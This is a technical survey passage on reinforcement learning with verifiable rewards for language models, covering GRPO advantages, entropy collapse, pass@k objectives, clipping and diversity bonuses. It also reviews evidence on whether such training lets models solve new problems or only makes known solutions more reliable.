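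The comparison also doesn't show which part of the recipe matters. Cai and colleagues didn't report results for a model trained on the same teacher solutions without the reinforcement stage, or for one trained on the same selection of problems without a teacher. The gain in pass@256 is large enough to take seriously, but much of it could come from the choice of problems.

### Noise in the parameters

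Random changes to tokens often produce nonsense, and random changes to the parameters may do less damage. Welleck and Cho (2020), in *MLE-Guided Parameter Search for Task Loss Minimization in Neural Sequence Modeling*, generate four candidate updates at each step. About half are small random changes, and the others are the likelihood update with random noise added. The program applies each candidate $\Delta_k$ to the model, generates an output for every prompt in the batch, and averages the resulting scores into a loss $C$, where lower is better. The actual update is a weighted average of the candidates:

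$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_k w_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,[C(\theta) - C(\theta + \Delta_k)]\big)}{g(\Delta_k)}$$

Here $g$ is the probability density from which the program drew the candidate, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the update favours the best candidates. The loss can be any black-box function. Generation can also use the same decoding method as the finished system, including greedy decoding, whereas REINFORCE has to sample.

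Welleck and Cho tested this on GPT-2, a small language model that often repeated itself endlessly when continuing Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding. The loss was the negative log-probability of the continuation under a fixed copy of the model. Parameter search reduced the share of continuations that never ended from 34.4% to 1.2%, and the share of repeated four-token sequences from 53% to 4.6%.

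The new continuations were also far too short, averaging 23 tokens compared with 108 for human text, partly because the loss favours short texts. A policy gradient with the same loss produced continuations averaging only four tokens, so parameter search exploited this bias less.

In German-to-English translation, the method raised BLEU only from 34.71 to 35.03. The four candidates usually had almost equal weights, so the reward had little influence on the direction of the update. Welleck and Cho suspect that random changes seldom improve much on the likelihood update when the score measures closeness to a reference. The method also has to generate outputs for the whole batch once per candidate. Welleck and Cho tested it only on models that are tiny by current standards.

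Adding noise to the parameters may also fail to produce an output like D. Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores of the four outputs and then take the most probable. B overtakes A about 5% of the time. D starts 9.1 below A and overtakes it less than once in a billion tries, so sampling from the unchanged model would find D much sooner. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so a single change might make a whole type of output more likely everywhere, but the search still has to find that change by chance, with four tries per step.

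## Keeping the reinforcement stage exploring

Reinforcement learning can make a model lose good outputs, because an output that becomes rarer appears in fewer later batches and so has fewer chances to recover. Most work on this problem in 2025 and 2026 starts from GRPO, which *ReAPO* (2026) calls the most popular method for training language models on automatically checked answers.

### How GRPO divides the credit

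GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and a share $q$ of the group is correct. The mean reward is then $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the standardised rewards, called advantages, are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

Every token in an output has the same advantage. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls a group silent if its outputs are all correct or all wrong, which makes every advantage zero. DAPO, a widely used extension of GRPO, discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This can take a lot of compute. In an experiment in *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), DAPO had to generate about three batches for every update.

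The advantage does not depend on how an output reached its answer. In an invented group of eight outputs, four solve the problem by strategy X and one solves it by strategy Y. Of the three wrong outputs, two attempt X and one attempts a third strategy, Z. GRPO gives each correct output an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29, so the correct X solutions together get four times as much credit as the Y solution. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, among equally rewarded outputs, each kind receives credit according to how often the model samples it. The common solution therefore gains probability faster and becomes even more common.

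### Why entropy falls

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculated how rewarding a single token changes the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution. If an update raises the score of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\,S, \qquad S = p\,(H + \log p)$$

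Entropy falls if $p$ is above $e^{-H}$ and rises if it is below. A GRPO update also lowers the scores of the other tokens, so the full expression compares $S$ with its average over the distribution:

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\big(S - \mathbb{E}[S]\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the advantage (and times a correction that is 1 for fresh samples). Suppose the four outputs of the earlier example are four possible next tokens. Their entropy is 0.358, and rewarding each one has the following effect.

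| Token | Probability | Entropy change, per unit of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.040 |
| B | 0.09 | +0.372 |
| C | 0.0099 | +0.230 |
| D | 0.0001 | +0.189 |

Penalising a token has the opposite effect. The four changes add up to zero when weighted by how often the model samples each token, so a reward unrelated to probability would leave entropy unchanged on average, to this order of approximation. Entropy falls when the likely tokens are also the rewarded ones. If A is right and the others are wrong, training rewards A and penalises the rest, and each of these updates lowers entropy. If A is wrong and B is right, entropy rises at first and falls only after B becomes the likely choice.

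The first case seems to be the usual one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) measured the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its score. According to *ENVS* (2026), they found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training under GRPO and three other algorithms. Yu, Li and Wu (*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, 2026) used the same covariance to predict entropy changes between saved checkpoints, and got the direction right in 42 of 44 cases.

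### Training for at least one success in k

One remedy is to change the objective from the success of a single output to pass@k. For a prompt with success probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

The update for each prompt is the ordinary one multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) interprets the factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ as the chance that the other $k-1$ outputs all fail, the case in which a success on the remaining output would matter.

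The table gives the weight for $k = 8$. It also gives the rate at which the correct output's score rises in a softmax with one score per output, where the ordinary rate is $p(1-p)$.

| Success probability | Weight | Ordinary rate | Rate under pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 7.46 | 0.0099 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 0.09 | almost 0 |

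Ordinary training moves the prompt with $p = 0.5$ about 25 times as fast as the one with $p = 0.01$. Under pass@8, the prompt with $p = 0.01$ moves nearly five times as fast as the other. The weight drops below 1 once $p$ passes about 0.26. It never exceeds $k$, so a prompt with $p = 0.0001$ still barely moves.

Because $p$ is unknown, the trainer has to estimate the weight from the group. For a group of $n$ outputs, $c$ of them correct, *RSPO* (2025) uses $k\binom{n-c}{k-1}\big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}$. With 16 outputs and $k = 8$, the weight is 8 if one output is correct and 0.01 if eight are.

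*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes that the weight is the same for every output to a given question. Pass@k training therefore does not favor solution Y over solution X. In the invented group with $k = 4$, the estimated weight is 0.11 for both. The training protects Y only indirectly, by reinforcing X less once the prompt is easy.

The pass@k objective doesn't encourage wrong outputs either. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong output's advantage, measured against the average for the prompt, is $-p(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is never positive. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* gives wrong outputs a positive reward, but then subtracts a baseline.

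### Pass@k training in practice

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, built the objective into GRPO. Their method considers every possible set of $k$ outputs from a group of $N$ and gives a set a reward of 1 if any output in it is correct. It standardises these rewards across sets, then averages the results over the sets that contain each output. No actual enumeration is necessary. If $N_-$ outputs are wrong, the average set reward and the advantage of a correct output are

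$$\bar R = 1-\binom{N_-}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar R}{\bar R}}$$

and the wrong outputs share an equal negative total. In the invented group with $k = 4$, every set of four includes a correct output, so all sets have the same reward and this method makes no update.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights somewhat, but training still shifts towards hard prompts. In GRPO, the total size of the advantages is largest at 50% accuracy. Chen, Qin and colleagues report that the peak moves to 25%, which matches their formula for 32 outputs and $k = 4$. With $k = 8$, the peak is at 12.5%.

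In pass@k training, a wrong output can share in the reward of a set that also contains a correct one, so the method might have worked just by rewarding some wrong outputs. To test this, the researchers flipped the reward for 10%, 30% or 50% of the wrong outputs in ordinary training. This lowered both pass@1 and pass@k, and flipping more rewards lowered them further. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which adds the model's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. A coefficient of 0.005 made the model collapse. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.003 did not, but they did worse than pass@k training, and performance declined as training went on.

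Entropy settled at a low value under ordinary training but stayed higher under pass@k training, where it rose from about step 200. The table gives results for two Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles.

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
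| Pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

The smaller model gained far more. Pass@k training seems to have helped most where ordinary training had stalled, as it had for the smaller model on cryptography puzzles. Ordinary training left that model at 1.2% on these puzzles, while the larger model reached 95.8%. Pass@k training raised the smaller model to 14.0%, and the ordinary training that followed raised it to 96.9%. Some of the gain in the last row may also come from the additional training.

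A larger $k$ shrinks the advantages and slows training, though a higher learning rate made up for this. Chen, Qin and colleagues also combined the two objectives. They ranked problems by the entropy of the model's outputs, then applied the pass@k advantage to the half with lower entropy and the ordinary advantage to the other half. This gave better results than either objective alone.

### Clipping the updates that lower entropy

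Pass@k training changes how much each prompt counts. Clipping methods work on single tokens, and GRPO already includes one. Because trainers often make several updates from one batch of outputs, GRPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its probability when sampled, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

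Once the probability ratio of a rewarded token passes $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, that token stops contributing to the update. With $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.2$, a token sampled at a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at about 0.012. A token sampled at 0.9 never reaches it, since its probability can't exceed 1. The upper limit therefore mostly restricts rare tokens, and rewarding rare tokens raises entropy.

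DAPO addresses this by raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ and leaving the lower limit unchanged, a method called clip-higher. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses random rewards to isolate the effect of the two limits. It proves that, under certain conditions, clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it. In its experiments, tuning the two limits prevented entropy collapse without requiring more samples.

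Wang and colleagues use their formula to choose tokens directly. They compute $S$ for every token in a batch, along with the batch average $\bar S$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and keep a token's update only if

$$-\mu^-\sigma \;\le\; S - \bar S \;\le\; \mu^+\sigma$$

A second version compares $S$ with its average over the vocabulary at that position, as in the formula for a GRPO update. Both versions were applied only to wrong outputs. Penalising an improbable token in these outputs lowers entropy, and the rule drops the most extreme cases. The table shows results on 500 held-out problems from the training collection.

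| Method | 7B, average accuracy | 7B, pass@8 | 14B, average accuracy | 14B, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.0% | 76.8% | 53.0% | 84.0% |
| Clipping by batch | 49.7% | 80.2% | 60.4% | 85.6% |
| Clipping by vocabulary | 49.7% | 79.0% | 61.9% | 86.6% |

On the AIME, pass@32 rose by up to 6.7 points, which is only two problems out of 30. Compared with GRPO, clipping also left more problems that the model solved sometimes rather than always or never, and the groups for those problems still contain both successes and failures.

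Cui, Zhang and colleagues had earlier used the covariance in a similar way. Their Clip-Cov method drops the updates of some tokens with very high covariance, and their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to such tokens. According to *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, the two methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a run in which Clip-Cov gave an early gain but response length later collapsed. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful learning, so the collection recommends reading entropy together with validation accuracy.

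### Variety in wording and variety in solutions

Yu and colleagues give a reason why entropy is hard to read by itself. Let $Y$ be a correct, validly reasoned output and $Z$ the strategy it uses. The entropy of such outputs splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(Y \mid Z)\big]$$

Entropy measures both variety in strategy and variety in how the model writes each strategy out. A model that always uses the same proof but words it in 100 equally likely ways has an entropy of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A model with two equally likely proofs and one fixed wording for each has an entropy of about 0.69, although it solves the problem in more ways. Overall entropy also includes wrong outputs. In all 12 trained and untrained models that Yu and colleagues compared, wrong outputs had higher token entropy than correct ones, so high entropy may mostly reflect uncertainty in wrong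 outputs.

One study trained Qwen2.5 models of three and seven billion parameters with six methods, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. GTPO, another GRPO variant, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH problems at the first attempt, close to GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. The gap widened with repeated sampling, with pass@64 at 85.6% and 89.6% for GTPO, compared with 93.0% for GRPO at both sizes.

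Variety in strategy was measured by grouping correct outputs by strategy and computing $\exp(H(Z))$, the effective number of strategies. Every method reduced this number, leaving the trained models with between 83.7% and 99.9% of the starting model's value. GTPO kept the least at both sizes. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but this comparison rests on 11 models, each from a single training run.

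Adding a term meant to increase variety doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Guided-RLVR* (2026), GRPO with an added entropy or repetition term produced less varied outputs than plain GRPO on both measures used.

### Rewarding a set of outputs

Poly-EPO includes variety in strategy in the objective itself. A language model acting as judge groups the outputs for a prompt by their reasoning strategy, and a set of $n$ outputs then earns

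$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x,y_i)\right)\times\frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}$$

Because the two factors multiply, a set scores well only if it is both accurate and varied. The trainer scores every set of $n$ sampled outputs and subtracts the average score from each set's score. Each output's advantage is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it. This advantage replaces GRPO's, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

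The table applies the rule to the invented group of eight, with sets of four. The columns use different scales, so only the signs and relative sizes within a column matter.

| Output | Number in group | GRPO | Pass@4 over sets | Poly-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, strategy X | 4 | +0.77 | 0 | +0.004 |
| Correct, strategy Y | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | +0.094 |
| Wrong, strategy X | 2 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.067 |
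| Wrong, strategy Z | 1 | −1.29 | 0 | +0.022 |

The rare correct strategy gains the most. The wrong attempt at Z gains more than the correct but common solutions, because it adds a third strategy to sets that already contain successes. Orney and colleagues intend this because a promising approach may fail several times before it works. The risk is that a hopeless approach would receive the same credit until it became common.

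By contrast, when an ordinary diversity bonus is added to each output's reward with a coefficient $\lambda$, a wrong output has a positive advantage only if $\lambda$ times its excess diversity is greater than $p$. If diversity runs from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, no wrong output can have a positive advantage once the model solves the prompt more than half the time.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 53,000 mathematics problems with eight outputs per prompt. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus such a bonus, computed from the same judge's groupings. Poly-EPO raised pass@k by up to 20% on the test sets. With about 32 samples or more, the other two did worse than the untrained model. Under GRPO, the number of distinct successful strategies per prompt began to shrink after about 200 steps. It held steady when the bonus was added and grew under Poly-EPO. The same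 small model judged strategies during training and for this count. Some of the growth could therefore come from exploiting the judge's biases, but the pass@k results don't depend on the judge.

In two artificial tasks with unlimited solutions, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. One task asks for any pair of numbers that satisfies an equation such as $y = x^2 + 3x + 7$, and counts each pair as a separate strategy, even though the same method finds both (1, 11) and (2, 17).

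### Rewarding correct outputs that are new

ExTra takes a more cautious approach and rewards novelty only when the answer is correct. It stores a numerical summary, or embedding, of recent correct outputs for each prompt. A new output $y$ with embedding $z$ earns the bonus

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = \mathbb{1}[R(x,y) > 0]\,\Big(1 - \max_{z'}\cos(z, z')\Big)$$

where $z'$ ranges over the stored embeddings and those of the other outputs in the group. The final advantage is GRPO's advantage plus $\gamma\, r_{\text{new}}$. Adding the bonus after standardisation keeps it from distorting the comparison between right and wrong answers. It also gives groups in which every output is correct something to learn from.

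ExTra's second mechanism handles groups in which every output is wrong. It picks the partial solution with the lowest average token entropy and later has the model continue from there. In a test on 600 partial solutions, low entropy predicted success better than 20 other measures did, but the correlation between entropy and success was weak, at −0.23.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with six outputs per prompt and averaged the results over six mathematics tests.

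| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Continuing partial solutions only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, with novelty measured by four-word sequences | 51.0% | 68.2% |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the gain. Continuing partial solutions lowers pass@16 when used alone, probably because it returns repeatedly to similar starting points. Counting new sequences of words, shown in the last row, rewards new wording even when the solution is the same. It gave nearly the same pass@1 as embeddings, but its pass@16 was five points lower. However, embeddings measure strategy only roughly, and they are slow to use. The full method added more than five minutes to each training step.

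The bonus also needs a moderate weight. With $\gamma = 5$ instead of 1, pass@1 dropped to 41.6% and pass@16 to 60.9%, both below GRPO. A second model, Nemotron-1.5B, had smaller gains of 1.0 point for pass@1 and 2.6 points for pass@16.

### Known successes and untried approaches

ExTra's bonus spreads probability over solutions the model has already found. This helps preserve coverage, but unlike Poly-EPO, ExTra gives no credit to an approach that hasn't worked yet.

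*ExpLang* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) guides exploration through the language in which the model reasons. For the first quarter of training, outputs in less-used languages earn a small bonus whether or not the answer is right. After that, the bonus goes to languages that have produced correct answers. On AIME 2025, the resulting four-billion-parameter model solved 53.3% of problems with repeated sampling, compared with 43.3% after English-only training, a difference of three problems. On a set of 100 hard problems, it solved 53%, while the English-only models solved 44% and 48%. These results suggest that changing the language can lead the model to different solutions as well as different wording.

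*Beyond Policy Rollouts* (2026) changes the outputs more directly by adding noise to an extra input vector in some rollouts. Like a higher temperature, this produces different attempts but doesn't favor some failures over others.

### Choosing a remedy

If most groups are entirely correct but the model still solves a minority of prompts only once in 10 or 100 attempts, pass@k training is a good fit because it shifts training toward those prompts. A stage of ordinary training can follow if users will see only one answer. If entropy drops sharply in the first few hundred steps and pass@k falls with it, adjusting the clipping limits is the easiest change to test. A drop in entropy doesn't need correcting if pass@k holds steady.

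When the correct outputs all use one strategy even though others exist, a novelty bonus for correct outputs is more suitable than clipping or pass@k training, which don't distinguish between strategies. If the model keeps repeating one failing strategy on prompts it occasionally solves, a set-level objective is worth the extra resources, provided someone checks the judge's groupings by hand.

None of these methods can identify a good output on a prompt where no rollout earns a reward. The advantages in GRPO and pass@k training are all zero there. Poly-EPO multiplies the variety of a set by its average reward, which is also zero. ExTra withholds its bonus, and the partial solutions it continues help only if one of them eventually succeeds. Entropy and diversity bonuses still change the model, but they push it equally towards useful and useless outputs. The trainer then needs more samples,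 easier related prompts, or outside help such as the privileged guidance in *POPE* (2026).

A model can also fall into this state during training. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of MATH problems at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that stated a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every output then failed, so in most updates the model had no differences in reward to learn from, and it did not recover.

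## Judging whether training reached anything new

Whether reinforcement learning appears to have found new outputs or only made known ones more frequent depends on how many samples the test draws. Suppose training raises D's probability in the four-output example from 0.0001 to 0.5. The starting model had a 2.5% chance of producing D in 256 samples, so D would probably look new in a test of that size. With 100,000 samples, the starting model would almost certainly have produced D too. Because a softmax gives every output some probability, a claim that an output is new means little unless it states the number of samples.

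### Starting models overtake trained ones

In the best-known test of this kind, published in April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared pass@k curves for models before and after reinforcement learning with a correct-or-not reward. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested two programming models and one model that answers questions about images. In the mathematics tests, they gave both versions of a model the same prompt without worked examples and used nucleus sampling at temperature 0.6.

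The trained models scored higher than the starting models at k = 1 in all three areas, but the starting models overtook them at larger k, usually within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

A separate experiment tracked one seven-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives results on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on 500 MATH problems.

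| Training steps | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, before most of the drop in pass@256. A shorter run would have kept nearly all of that gain and lost little coverage.

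An average can fall even when a model solves some new problems, so Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, a seven-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Of about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

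Lucky guesses don't explain the starting models' lead. In the hand check of rarely solved grade-school problems described earlier, the starting model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23. The curves also crossed on the programming tests, where guessing a working program is close to impossible.

The perplexity analysis is less convincing. Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the trained model to each of two AIME problems and computed their perplexity under the starting model. The values matched the lower part of the range for the starting model's own responses, which suggests that the starting model could easily have written them. But perplexity averages over tokens, so one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only 1.4%, even though it makes that exact response too unlikely to sample in practice.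 The coverage profile avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of whole outputs.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether reduced variety explained why the trained model fell behind the starting model. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but it still fell short of the starting model. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts also helped a little, while a KL penalty lowered pass@128. They suggest that ineffective exploration may be the underlying cause, because outputs that pretraining made very unlikely are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. None of their experiments tests that explanation directly.

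### Distillation as a comparison

If narrow search is what limits a model, training it on outputs from a stronger model should widen the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a distilled version, which was fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the starting model's at every k, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning showed the usual crossing.

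Those released models differed in their training data as well as their training method. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made a closer comparison by training the same starting model on one mathematics data set, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with a reinforcement learning method, DAPO. With 256 samples per question, the starting model solved 63.2% of Minerva, the supervised model 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.1%. With one sample, DAPO was ahead, at 40.8% against 36.0%. DAPO reduced the number of questions solved on four of six tests, and supervised fine-tuning on none.

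Supervised training doesn't always have this effect, since fine-tuning lowered pass@k in several experiments described earlier. But it can supply solutions that the model would rarely sample. The curriculum of Cai and colleagues, which also raised pass@256, relied partly on a teacher's solutions.

### The case for longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve if it continues for long enough, especially in areas where the starting model is weak. They start from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and train it with a version of GRPO that uses separate clipping limits, discards silent groups and adds a KL penalty. They also periodically reset the reference model used in the penalty.

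Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested two versions of the trained model. They sorted questions by whether each model answered correctly at least once in up to 8,192 samples. The table includes four other trained models for comparison.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
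| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. But 39 of the 48 questions that ProRL's second version gained were outside mathematics, which fits the claim that expansion is more likely in less familiar areas. On three types of puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, ProRL's first version stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the starting model's 40% with 1,024.

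Some of the gains may come from answer format. ProRL was trained on puzzles from the same collection, so it could write answers in a format the checker accepted. The starting model often gave the right digits with the wrong spacing, or a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu, Xuan and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker less strict about format before comparing the models, so their scores differ from those ProRL's developers reported.

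Other evidence for expansion comes from programming. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its seven-billion-parameter model solved about 10% more of LiveCodeBench v6 than its starting model at every k up to 1,024. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested the same two models at k = 2,048 and measured 64.1% before training and 63.4% after. Neither paper explains the difference, and doubling the number of samples seems unlikely to account for all of it. A successor, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), led by 5% on the same programming test at k = 128. On the AIME, its lead shrank from 8.3% at k = 8 to 1.2% at k = 128, which the paper attributes to the small number of possible answers.

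*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training runs in which success on programming puzzles stayed very low for a long time and then rose abruptly. The paper takes this as support for the view that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. But a rare solution that the model already had would also improve slowly at first and then quickly, because the softmax update raises an output's score in proportion to its probability. Determining whether the solution was new requires a large-k measurement of the starting model.

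Training may also make familiar steps reliable enough to complete long solutions, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training, perhaps on shorter problems, raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 12% of the time. A test with 256 samples would then count the problem as newly solved, even though the model could already write every step.

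### Tests from 2026

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They tracked which of 976 problems from three other tests the model could solve during training, with 256 samples per problem. The starting model solved 711. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the starting model had missed. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of those 265 and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

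Some of these changes are due to luck in sampling. Suppose a model hasn't changed, and it solves a problem $c$ times in two sets of 256 samples. The chance that all the successes fall in the second set is

$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

which is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Of the 38 gains at the end of training, 21 rested on a single correct output and only three on five or more. With so many problems tested, a few could reach five by luck. The losses are better established, because the starting model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

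Chen, Zheng and colleagues trace the declines to training on problems that the model can already solve. A problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but still concentrates probability on the model's most frequent solutions. To test this explanation, they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Their loss function penalised wrong outputs without subtracting a group average, so these updates pushed the model away from its failed attempts. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult tests, while ordinary training lowered it.

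That is the best evidence here that the choice of training outputs affects which problems the model can still solve. It is weaker evidence that training found new solutions, because the selected problems include many that the model could already solve. If the model has a 90% chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts, it still has a 93% chance of failing eight times in a row. Some of the gain may therefore come from making those rare solutions more common.

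*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) approaches the question through the length limit on answers. It compares 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models their reinforcement learning started from. Yang splits each gain in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from completing an answer within the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts.

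At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the combined changes in finishing and reliability. On the problems where the trained models had gained most from finishing at 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the starting models scored 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80 on the same problems. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, the gain was mostly in reliability.

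Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four test sets. A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed eight times, so Yang checked 121 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. The starting model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model when both models' answers were regenerated. Of the remaining 12, nine differed only in the form of the answer and three showed a real difference in the physics.

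Two other papers reach similar conclusions. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the coverage at risk is on prompts that the starting model solves only occasionally, since there is little to lose on prompts it never solves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the model's output distribution but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

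The 2026 results favour Yue and colleagues' view that standard training mostly makes known solutions more reliable, but they don't support the stronger claim that it can never reach anything new. Some problems become solvable at a fixed budget, though ordinary training usually makes more problems unsolvable at that budget than solvable. The method also matters, since Orney and colleagues reported higher pass@k when training rewarded varied sets of answers.

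### What a success at large k is worth

At large k, a model is more likely to reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking at random would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts with a probability of 64%, and almost certainly in 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, and the hand checks found real solutions at moderate k, but a single success among 8,192 samples may still be a lucky guess. A checker that occasionally accepts a wrong answer causes the same problem.

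The scoring rule can affect measured results more than the training does. Wu, Xuan and colleagues measured a pass@256 of 63.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, while Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured 80.9% with the same temperature, nucleus setting and number of samples. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was correct, and they note that this rule raised scores especially on Minerva. The two groups' figures for the same model on MATH and OlympiadBench differ by less than half a point, so the scoring rule probably explains most of the Minerva gap.

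The sampling temperature can also bias the comparison towards one model. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while the trained model changed little. Comparing both models at a single high temperature would therefore understate the starting model's range, and comparing them at a low temperature might understate the trained model's.

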